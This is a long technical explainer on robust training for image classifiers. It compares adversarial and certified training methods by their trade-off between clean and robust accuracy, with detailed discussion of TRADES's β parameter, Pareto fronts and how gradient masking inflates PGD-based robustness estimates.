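# Comparing robust training methods by their clean accuracy and robust accuracy trade-off curves

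## What do clean accuracy, robust accuracy and a Pareto front measure?

Robust training methods teach image classifiers to give the right answer even after someone has made small, deliberate changes to the image. These changes, called adversarial perturbations, can be too slight for a person to notice and still make a conventionally trained network misclassify the image. The two main approaches are adversarial training and certified training. Adversarial training exposes the network to attacks while it learns, and researchers then test it with further attacks. Certified training trains the network so that software can prove it resists these changes, and researchers use those proofs to evaluate it.

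Methods in both branches usually make the network less accurate on ordinary, unaltered images. Most also have at least one setting that controls how much of this accuracy the user gives up for resistance to attack. So when one network does better under attack and another does better on unaltered images, the cause may be a better training method or only a different choice of setting.

### Perturbations, attacks and adversarial training

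The most common limit on a perturbation lets each colour value in the image change by at most a fixed amount, the perturbation radius ε. Digital images usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps on that scale. The limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no entry of the perturbation δ exceeds ε in absolute value.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out what became the standard way of finding such perturbations and of training against them. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from the original image or from a random point near it and repeats one step:

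x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network with parameters θ does worse on the true label y. The gradient gives the direction in which each colour value should move to raise the loss, α is the step size, and Π pulls the image back inside the permitted radius whenever a step overshoots. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. PGD adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images it runs PGD against the current network, keeps the true labels, and then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. The aim is to minimise the average of the worst loss within the radius:

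min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

PGD can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network assigns the right class a probability very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. For one published defence, dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy without changing any of the network's decisions.

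Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the gap was more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it is now the usual test.

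The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two methods. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained the same network architecture with 21 methods, most of them variants of PGD adversarial training that need less computation. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the method SSAT had 51.46% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 46.31% for PGD adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, SSAT's accuracy was 38.33%, below the 44.33% of PGD adversarial training.

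### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation within the radius. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 colour values, and at a radius of 8/255 most of them can take 17 different values each. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) explains that checking all the possibilities is computationally intractable in general. Researchers therefore estimate an upper or lower bound on robust accuracy.

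An attack that finds a harmful perturbation shows that the image is not robust, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. The share of images that survive the attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower that share.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier, a program that reasons about whole ranges of inputs, proves that the network answers correctly under every permitted perturbation. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates the simplest such method, interval bound propagation (IBP), with the toy network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU output between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2. This single calculation covers every input in that range. For a classifier, the verifier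 has to show that the right class outscores all the others throughout the permitted region. The computed ranges are often wider than the network's true output range, and more exact methods can run out of time, so some robust images go unproved and certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Mao and colleagues measured both sides for the same networks. Their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 2/255 include the following, where MTL-IBP is a certified training method that mixes the PGD loss with the IBP loss:

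| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |

The true robust accuracy of the IBP network lies in a range about 0.1 percentage points wide. For the MTL-IBP network it is between 64.41% and 67.69%, and for the PGD network between about 0% and 72.41%. The PGD network's lower bound is so low because its robustness is hard to prove. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, but this is not evidence that the network is easy to fool.

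If attacked accuracy is lower than certified accuracy, the evaluation contains an error, so comparing the two is a useful check. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) applies AutoAttack to its certified networks for this purpose and reports that attacked accuracy is no lower than certified accuracy at any radius.

Each of these figures applies only to a particular perturbation radius. When Mao and colleagues trained and tested a PGD network at a radius of 8/255, its clean accuracy was 78.71% and its accuracy under attack was 35.93%.

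### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced the training method TRADES, split the failures under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, and natural error is one minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes. The identity holds because an input counts toward robust error only if the classifier already gets it wrong, or gets it right but some permitted change moves the input across the boundary. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy minus boundary error and can never exceed clean accuracy.

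In the table above, the PGD network has a natural error of 11.33% and a boundary error of at least 16.26%, which could be higher because a stronger attack might find more errors. MTL-IBP has a natural error of 21.18% and a boundary error between 11.13% and 14.41%. So the MTL-IBP network makes more mistakes on ordinary images, but an attack can change fewer of its correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues show with a toy example how the two errors can conflict. Inputs are numbers spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε. With ε = 0.1 there are ten strips, starting with negative from 0 to 0.1 and positive from 0.1 to 0.2. The Bayes optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible natural error, reproduces the strips, so its natural error is 0. But every input lies within 0.1 of a strip with the other label.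 The input 0.34 is positive, but a shift of 0.05 takes it to 0.29, where the classifier predicts negative. Boundary error and robust error are therefore both 1. A constant classifier that always outputs positive is wrong on half the inputs, but it has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is 0 and its robust error is 1/2.

| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
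| Bayes optimal classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant classifier | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The conflict depends on the convention that a perturbed input keeps its original label. The Bayes classifier's answer at 0.29 is correct for that point, and it counts as an error only because the input started at 0.34. The two classes are closer together than the perturbation can reach. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) notes that a trade-off is unavoidable under such conditions, but that the evidence suggests classes in real data are well separated. The toy example alone therefore does not show how much of the loss on photographs is inherent. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructed a different distribution with a similar conflict.

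### Operating points, curves and fronts

A trained model's operating point is its pair of clean and robust accuracies. One point dominates another if it is at least as high on both accuracies and higher on at least one. In the toy example, the Bayes classifier is at (1, 0) and the constant classifier is at (1/2, 1/2), so neither dominates the other.

A classifier can compromise between them by following the true labels on the first 2m strips and answering "positive" everywhere else. With ε = 0.1 and m = 2, its clean accuracy is 0.7 and its robust accuracy is 0.3. Each increase of 1 in m raises clean accuracy by 0.1 and lowers robust accuracy by 0.1. The number m is a trade-off parameter, a setting that raises one accuracy mainly by lowering the other. Varying m gives operating points that form a trade-off curve, which here is a line on which the two accuracies sum to 1.

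No classifier can get above this line. Each input in a negative strip can be paired with the input exactly 0.1 to its right, in the next positive strip. If a classifier labels one input in a pair correctly under every permitted change, it must give the other the same label, which is wrong for that input. The share of inputs it gets robustly right therefore cannot exceed the share it gets wrong, so its clean and robust accuracy cannot sum to more than 1.

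Researchers can't do such a derivation for photographs, so they know a method's curve only at the settings where they have trained a network. *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020), for example, trained several networks per method, with training radii from 2/255 to 10/255, and plotted each method's clean accuracy against its robustness. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an accuracy-perturbation curve, which follows a single trained network as the attack radius grows, whereas a trade-off curve fixes the attack radius used in testing and varies the training.

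Suppose an old method has been run at three settings and a new one at a single setting, with these invented results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A (old method) | 88% | 44% |
| B (old method) | 84% | 50% |
| C (old method) | 80% | 53% |
| D (new method) | 83% | 49% |

The Pareto front of a set consists of the points that no other point in the set dominates, which here are A, B and C. D is not on the front because B has both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy. Comparing D with A alone would hide this and show a gain of five points in robust accuracy.

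If D had reached 54% robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, it would dominate C and, assuming the old method's curve falls steadily from B to C, lie beyond that curve. A result of 82% clean and 52% robust accuracy would be harder to interpret. It would join the front because no old point dominates it, but it would sit only half a percentage point above the straight line between B and C, and the old method might reach it at an untried setting. A comparison at matched clean accuracy, in which the old method is tuned to 82% clean accuracy and robust accuracy is compared there, would show whether it can.

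The word "front" has two meanings in this literature, and they support different conclusions. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) trained each certified method at many settings and kept the undominated results as that method's front, which approximates the best trade-offs the method can achieve. They also pooled these results into one joint front per benchmark to see which methods contribute to it and in which region.

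A front can instead run over many methods with one setting each. Among the 21 methods that Pan and Yao trained on CIFAR-10, only three are undominated on clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy:

- PGD adversarial training, at 85.35% clean and 44.33% robust
- GAT, a single-step method with an added regularisation term, at 85.10% and 49.15%
- PGD adversarial training with weight averaging, which averages the network's parameters over the course of training, at 82.36% and 50.49%

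Pan and Yao's Pareto charts plot AutoAttack accuracy against training time, so they show a different trade-off from this front. The front here shows which of these trained models a user might reasonably pick, but the other 18 methods are not necessarily worse, since each might reach it at another setting. Plain PGD adversarial training is on the front because its clean accuracy is a quarter of a point higher than GAT's, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.14 for each method. Its robust accuracy is almost five points lower than GAT's.

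Fronts of the same kind can be drawn from public leaderboards. The best known is RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up to test published models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on it at a radius of 8/255, each with one clean and one AutoAttack accuracy. These models differ in architecture and in the use of extra training data as well as in training method, so a gap between two of them may have nothing to do with the training method.

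Whether one network dominates another also depends on which measure of robustness is on the vertical axis. In the results of Mao and colleagues at a perturbation size of 2/255, the PGD network dominates the MTL-IBP network when the axis shows accuracy under attack, but neither dominates the other when it shows certified accuracy.

To show an improvement, a new method needs an operating point beyond the old method's curve, not just elsewhere on it. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) makes this comparison for perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which aims to resist several kinds of perturbation at once. Some PAT models had lower clean accuracy than models from ordinary adversarial training, but on both datasets tested, at least one PAT model surpassed the Pareto front of adversarial training. Such a result is stronger evidence when the old method has been tuned thoroughly, because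 a new point can fall into a gap between two tested settings and join the front without its method being any better.

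## How does the beta parameter of TRADES trace a trade-off curve?

Zhang and colleagues based TRADES on splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error. The loss has one term for each, and the trade-off parameter β weights the boundary term.

### The loss

Natural error and boundary error both count mistakes, and a very small change in a network's parameters usually leaves such a count unchanged. Training by gradients therefore has nothing to follow. Zhang and colleagues replaced the counts with quantities that change gradually and that together limit how large the robust error can be. Their theory covers two classes, with labels y of +1 or −1 and a network output f(x) whose sign gives the predicted class:

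min over f of E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

The function φ can be, for example, the hinge loss φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0). If x lies within ε of the decision boundary, then for some permitted x′, f(x′) is zero or has the opposite sign to f(x). The product f(x)·f(x′) is then zero or negative, so φ is at least 1. The average of this term over all inputs is therefore at least as large as the boundary error for any positive λ.

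To handle more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues put a loss such as cross-entropy in the place of φ and moved λ outside it, a step they describe as a heuristic. In practice, researchers use this form:

min over θ of E[ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which measures how much the probabilities q on the perturbed image differ from the probabilities p on the clean image, and is zero when they are identical. Only the cross-entropy term uses the true label, so the divergence term can also be computed on unlabelled images.

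A hypothetical example shows how β works. Two networks classify an image into one of two classes. On the clean image, network A assigns the true class a probability of 0.9 and network B assigns it 0.7. Under the worst permitted perturbation, both assign it 0.6.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the clean image | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| Divergence between the two predictions | 0.226 | 0.022 |
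| TRADES loss at β = 1 | 0.332 | 0.378 |
| TRADES loss at β = 6 | 1.463 | 0.486 |

At β = 1, the more confident network A has the lower loss. At β = 6, network B has the lower loss because its prediction changes less. The two losses are equal at a β of about 1.2.

PGD adversarial training gives both networks the same loss, −log 0.6 = 0.511, because its loss depends only on the perturbed image. It has no separate clean term to weight against a robust term, so at a given radius and training recipe it yields one operating point, whereas TRADES yields a curve. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of robust training choices, fixes β at 1 on the ground that a tunable β would give TRADES an unfair advantage. This equalises the tuning effort, but it compares PGD adversarial training with a single point near the high-clean-accuracy end of the TRADES curve.

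### The algorithm

For each batch of training images, TRADES goes through three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image x to get a starting point x′.
2. Move x′ by K steps of PGD, x′ ← Π[ x′ + η₁ · sign(∇ KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))) ], where η₁ is the step size. The attack tries to raise the divergence from the clean prediction, not the loss on the true label.
3. Average CE + β · KL over the batch and adjust the network's parameters to lower it.

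With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise in step 1 is only about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 scale, but the attack would fail without it. At x′ = x the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, zero, and its gradient is also zero. PGD would therefore return the clean image unchanged. The attack in PGD adversarial training can start from the clean image because the loss on the true label generally has a non-zero gradient there.

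β plays no part in step 2. For a given network the attack looks for the same perturbation at any β, and the weight matters only when the parameters change in step 3.

As β goes to zero, only the cross-entropy on clean images remains, which is ordinary training. As β goes to infinity, any difference between the clean and perturbed predictions outweighs every classification mistake, and the network can remove that difference by giving all images the same probabilities. In the example with alternating strips, Zhang and colleagues note that the solution tends to the Bayes optimal classifier as β goes to zero and to the constant classifier as β goes to infinity.

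In the same limit, a network trained on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, would have 10% clean and 10% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore has to peak at some value of β and then fall.

### Notation

In the original paper, the weight is 1/λ, so a larger λ means less robustness. Most later papers write β for 1/λ, but others use λ for the weight itself. For example, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets λ = 5 for TRADES, which corresponds to β = 5. Under the original convention, λ = 5 would mean β = 0.2. In the results below, robust accuracy differs by almost 13 points between β = 0.2 and β = 5.

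*Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses β for a different weight, that of an extra term that can be added to either PGD adversarial training or TRADES. Changing this β had only a moderate effect on clean accuracy and left accuracy under PGD-20 fairly stable.

### The 2019 sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β from 0.1 to 5. They used a radius of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), ten attack steps in training, and PGD-20 in testing. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the points of robust accuracy gained for each point of clean accuracy lost relative to the row above.

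| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.33 |

The robust accuracy gained per point of clean accuracy lost falls by a factor of about 19 from one end of the table to the other. Robust accuracy rises only while boundary error falls faster than natural error grows, and it peaks where the two changes cancel. From β = 0.1 to 0.2, boundary error fell by 12.9 points and natural error rose by 1.75. From β = 4 to 5, boundary error fell by 1.57 points and natural error rose by 1.18, so robust accuracy rose by only 0.39 points.

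Single steps in this table are not very precise. The paper gives a spread of ±0.19 and ±0.33 for the robust accuracies at β = 4 and 5, so the gain of 0.39 between them is hardly larger than the noise. The table merges the four steps between β = 0.2 and β = 1 into one. Their separate rates vary from about 2 to 5 because clean accuracy changed by only a few tenths of a point in most of them. But the overall decline is far larger than these uncertainties.

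Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method is not very sensitive to λ, and that any β from 1 to 10 gives both high robustness and high accuracy. That is reasonable advice for a user who wants a decent model, but the differences within that range are large for a comparison of methods. Between β = 1 and β = 5, clean accuracy fell by 5.3 points and robust accuracy rose by 6.0.

The rate at which TRADES exchanges clean accuracy for robust accuracy changes with β, which also makes it hard to judge a result by its gains and losses alone. A new method that gains one point of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it loses does worse than TRADES between β = 1 and 2, but three times as well as TRADES between β = 4 and 5. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) found a similarly nonlinear trade-off for its method on a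 dataset of clothing images, and noted that this makes two methods difficult to compare directly.

The shape of the curve also depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested the same ten values of beta on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.1. Robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Over the whole range, robust accuracy rose about 18 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, so the curve is nearly vertical. They suggest that this is because the task is easier. Testing a method only on MNIST would therefore show little about how it trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

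### Where the curve bends back

The 2019 sweep stops at β = 5, before robust accuracy has peaked. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) went further with a smaller network, a ResNet-10, also on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.64% | 16.52% |
| 1 | 83.69% | 35.27% |
| 3 | 80.20% | 42.53% |
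| 5 | 78.39% | 44.40% |
| 7 | 76.74% | 45.04% |
| 9 | 75.61% | 45.38% |
| 11 | 74.46% | 44.86% |
| 13 | 73.46% | 45.09% |
| 15 | 72.80% | 44.80% |

Robust accuracy peaked at β = 9. The networks at β = 11, 13 and 15 had lower robust accuracy and up to 2.8 points lower clean accuracy, so raising β past the peak no longer trades one for the other. The differences in robust accuracy at high β are small enough that another run might move the peak to 7 or 13, but there is no sign of further improvement.

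The decline here is gentle. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports a much more abrupt drop with a different loss, which it uses to train networks for randomised smoothing, a certification method based on a network's predictions for many noisy copies of an image. On 500 CIFAR-10 test images, clean accuracy fell from 51.6% to 9.4% when the regularisation weight was raised from 20 to 24. The lower figure is about what a network would get by always predicting the same class. Because the two losses differ, it is unclear whether TRADES would collapse as suddenly at a very large β.

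### How 6 became the default

After the ResNet-18 sweep, Zhang and colleagues chose β = 1 and β = 6, the latter just outside the sweep's range, for their main experiments, including the comparison with PGD adversarial training. On the larger network they used there, a WideResNet-34-10, β = 1 gave 88.64% clean and 49.14% PGD-20 accuracy, and β = 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Raising β from 1 to 6 therefore gained 2.0 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. The ResNet-18 gained only 1.1 points per point lost over a similar range, from β = 1 to β = 5.

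The β = 6 network became the public reference model for TRADES. Zhang, Yu and colleagues offer it for download on their code page and invite others to attack it. They write there that β can lie between 1 and 10, but don't recommend a single value.

Later work mostly kept beta at 6. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) used this value for both a small network and a ResNet-18. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) tried seven values for the weight of its own regulariser while keeping beta at 6.

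*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) sets β = 6 in all its TRADES experiments, citing the original recommendation for CIFAR-10, although the study also includes medical images. It keeps settings fixed to test how well methods work on new datasets without tuning. But a single β gives only one point on each dataset's TRADES curve and leaves the rest unknown.

Other papers have used β values of 1, 3, 5 or 9. On the ResNet-10 above, changing β from 1 to 9 shifts clean accuracy by 8 points and robust accuracy by 10, so two TRADES baselines can be quite different models. A value that suits one setting may fail in another. The ResNet-10 study chose β = 9 for perturbations with a limit on the change to each colour value. TRADES then gave no reasonable robustness when the limit was on the perturbation's overall Euclidean length, and the study gives an unsuitable β as a possible reason.

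### Why equal β is not an equal trade

Setting β to 6 in two methods does not by itself make the comparison fair, because β only weights two terms of a loss, and the resulting accuracies also depend on everything else in training. At β = 5, the ResNet-18 reached 81.72% clean and 50.64% robust accuracy, while the ResNet-10 reached 78.39% and 44.40%. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, also affects the results. When *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) raised it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 in TRADES, clean accuracy rose by about 1 point and AutoAttack accuracy by about 4.

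Adding a term to the TRADES loss changes the effect of β. *Improving the Robustness and Generalization of Deep Neural Network* (2022) adds a term called confidence threshold reduction (CTR). As β went from 1 to 6, clean accuracy fell more slowly with CTR than in plain TRADES, so a user of CTR can set β higher for the same loss of clean accuracy.

Varying β to compare methods at similar clean accuracy is fairer than comparing them at one shared β, and it better supports a claim of improvement. *MemLoss* (2025), which reuses adversarial examples from earlier in training, lowered β from 4 to 1.5 in plain TRADES and compared robust accuracy at similar levels of clean accuracy. MemLoss combined with TRADES was more robust than plain TRADES across the range.

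### When PGD overstates the robustness of TRADES

All the curves so far measure robust accuracy with PGD, which gives only an upper bound. For the public β = 6 model, Zhang and colleagues' code page lists a robust accuracy of 56.61% under PGD-20, 53.08% under AutoAttack and 52.92% under the strongest attack submitted. If the gap between PGD and a stronger attack were the same at every β, using the stronger attack would lower the curve without changing its shape.

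*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy can vary a great deal between TRADES runs that differ only in random seed. One ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with β = 3 had 53.63% clean accuracy, 24.41% under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another had 55.93% clean accuracy, 28.72% under PGD and 10.42% under AutoAttack. The second network has higher clean and PGD accuracy than the first, but about half its accuracy under AutoAttack.

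Most of the discrepancy came from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that works without gradients. An attack with access to the gradients should normally do better than one without. When it does worse, the likely cause is gradient masking: harmful perturbations exist, but the network's gradients no longer lead to them. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points, and they counted such runs on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1:

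| β | Batches of 128 images | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Low β, small batches and high learning rates all made instability more likely. With batches of 128, cutting the learning rate to 0.01 removed the instability at β = 3 but not at β = 1, where all ten runs stayed unstable.

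Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the divergence term. During training, the attack pushes the clean and perturbed predictions apart, and the parameter update pulls them together. The network can bring them together by becoming truly less sensitive to perturbations, or by making its loss surface so rugged that the attack gets stuck. In unstable runs, accuracy on the perturbed training images sometimes rose above accuracy on the clean ones, which suggests that the network had overfitted to the training attack. The gradient of the divergence term also spiked when the instability began, while the cross-entropy gradient stayed fairly steady.

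Their remedy monitors how well the attack converges. If it converges poorly in one epoch (one pass through the training data), they add noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. Average AutoAttack accuracy on the affected seeds rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of normal runs.

The effect on a measured curve is clearest in a further experiment on CIFAR-100, in which Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training, as is common practice:

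| β | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% |
| 6 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% |

Under PGD, the curve is almost flat. Lowering β from 6 to 1 appears to raise clean accuracy by 7 points and lower robust accuracy by only 0.6 points, and the β = 1 network dominates the β = 3 network. Under AutoAttack, the curve is steep and all three networks are on the Pareto front. Lowering β from 3 to 1 reduces robust accuracy by 18 points. A researcher who drew the curve with PGD would pick β = 1, the least robust of the three settings. Choosing the best epoch by PGD accuracy, another common practice, can make this worse, because gradient masking inflates PGD accuracy.

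The problem seems much rarer on CIFAR-10. With batches of 256, Li and colleagues found one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) likewise found no masking in the TRADES model it tested, as simple PGD and AutoAttack gave equivalent results. The part of the 2019 curve from β = 3 upwards is therefore probably too high but roughly the right shape.

The low-β part of the curve is less certain. The 2019 sweep used batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 and values of β down to 0.1, the conditions that favoured gradient masking on CIFAR-100. *SOAR* (2020) reports the same figures as the ResNet-10 sweep above and adds longer attacks. Going from 20 to 200 PGD steps lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points at β = 9 and by 2 points at β = 0.1. Longer PGD attacks still follow the same gradients, so they can't rule out masking, and the true robust accuracy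 at low β may be lower still.

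## Which other settings trade clean accuracy for robustness?

β belongs to TRADES, but most other methods also have a setting that moves them along a trade-off curve. Some of these settings act during training, as β does, so each operating point needs a new network. Others let the user choose the operating point after training.

### The training radius

PGD adversarial training has no β, but the training radius in its loss, ε_train, can also control the trade-off. Researchers trace a curve by varying ε_train while keeping the test radius fixed. Setting ε_train = 0 gives ordinary training. A larger ε_train penalises wrong answers further from each training image, which favours a decision boundary that stays away from the images, even if some of them end up on the wrong side.

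As the radius grows, the curve must eventually bend back, as it does for large β. At a radius of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network outputs only one set of probabilities for that grey image, so it minimizes its worst-case loss by assigning the same probabilities to every image.

The effect on clean accuracy is already large at ordinary radii. The PGD network that Mao and colleagues trained at 8/255 had about 10 points less clean accuracy than the one they trained at 2/255. The two networks' robust accuracies do not belong on one curve, because they were tested at different radii.

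*Overfitting or Underfitting?*, whose CIFAR-10 sweep ran from 2/255 to 10/255, compared several methods with its own, APART. APART learns the perturbation's starting point and step sizes during training and also perturbs the inputs of the network's inner blocks. An epoch took 29 seconds with APART and 133 seconds with ten-step PGD adversarial training (PGD-10).

With the usual training radius of 8/255, APART reached 82.45% clean accuracy and 49.30% accuracy under PGD-20 on a small residual network. It was better on both measures than PGD-10, which reached 82.05% and 47.43%. F+FGSM, which takes a single large attack step from a random starting point, had higher clean accuracy (83.81%) but lower accuracy under PGD-20 (46.06%). In the sweep over training radii, APART's points lie above and to the right of the other methods' points, which suggests that F+FGSM would not have matched APART by training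 at a slightly larger radius. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluation had used AutoAttack instead of PGD-20.

There is no such sweep for the larger WideResNet-34-10, which has results only at 8/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 86.43% | 47.12% |
| Free-8 | 85.54% | 47.68% |
| F+FGSM | 85.10% | 46.37% |
| APART | 84.75% | 51.10% |
| ATTA-10 | 83.80% | 54.33% |

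Free-8 updates the network and the perturbation in the same pass, and ATTA-10 reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. Every method except F+FGSM is on the Pareto front, so these results alone don't rank the other four.

### A weighted sum of clean and adversarial loss

PGD adversarial training uses only perturbed images. Adding the loss on the unaltered images gives it a second trade-off parameter, a weight w between 0 and 1:

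min over θ of E[ (1 − w) · L(θ, x, y) + w · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

This is ordinary training at w = 0 and PGD adversarial training at w = 1. Papers often write w as λ, which is easy to confuse with the λ of TRADES.

The weighted sum resembles the TRADES loss, but its second term compares the perturbed prediction with the true label, not with the clean prediction. It therefore doesn't reward a stable prediction in itself. In the earlier example of two networks, TRADES with β = 6 gives a lower loss for B, whose prediction changes less under attack, than for A, which is more confident. The weighted sum at w = 0.5 is 0.308 for A and 0.434 for B. It is lower for A at every w below 1, and the two are equal at w = 1.

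The weighted sum's curve ends at PGD adversarial training at the chosen radius, while β can be increased without limit.

*Sparse Mixture Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) reports both ends of the curve for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. With w = 0, the network had 94.81% clean accuracy and 0.84% robust accuracy under PGD. With w = 1, it had 87.43% and 55.72%. Over the whole range, robust accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, but the rate at any particular w could be very different.

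### One network with an adjustable weight

Tracing this curve means training a separate network for each w. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, instead trained one network that takes w as an input. The user can then change w at test time. Their method, OAT, repeats four steps during training:

1. Draw a value of w for each image in the batch, by default from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
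2. Generate the perturbed images with seven steps of PGD.
3. Run the network with w as an extra input and compute the weighted loss with the same w.
4. Adjust the shared parameters to lower that loss.

The network receives w as a vector of 128 numbers. Small additional networks use this vector to compute a scale γ and a shift b for each channel (one of the parallel feature maps inside a layer). The channel's values h then become γ·h + b. The same image can therefore produce different internal features, and a different answer, when w changes.

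The first version of OAT did much worse than separately trained networks. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each channel by its mean and variance. In networks trained separately at fixed w, these statistics were similar for all values of w above zero but quite different at w = 0, so a single set didn't suit both cases. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, changing w from 0.1 to 1 barely affected the first version's robust accuracy, which stayed between 61.81% and 62.62%, and its clean accuracy stayed below 94%.

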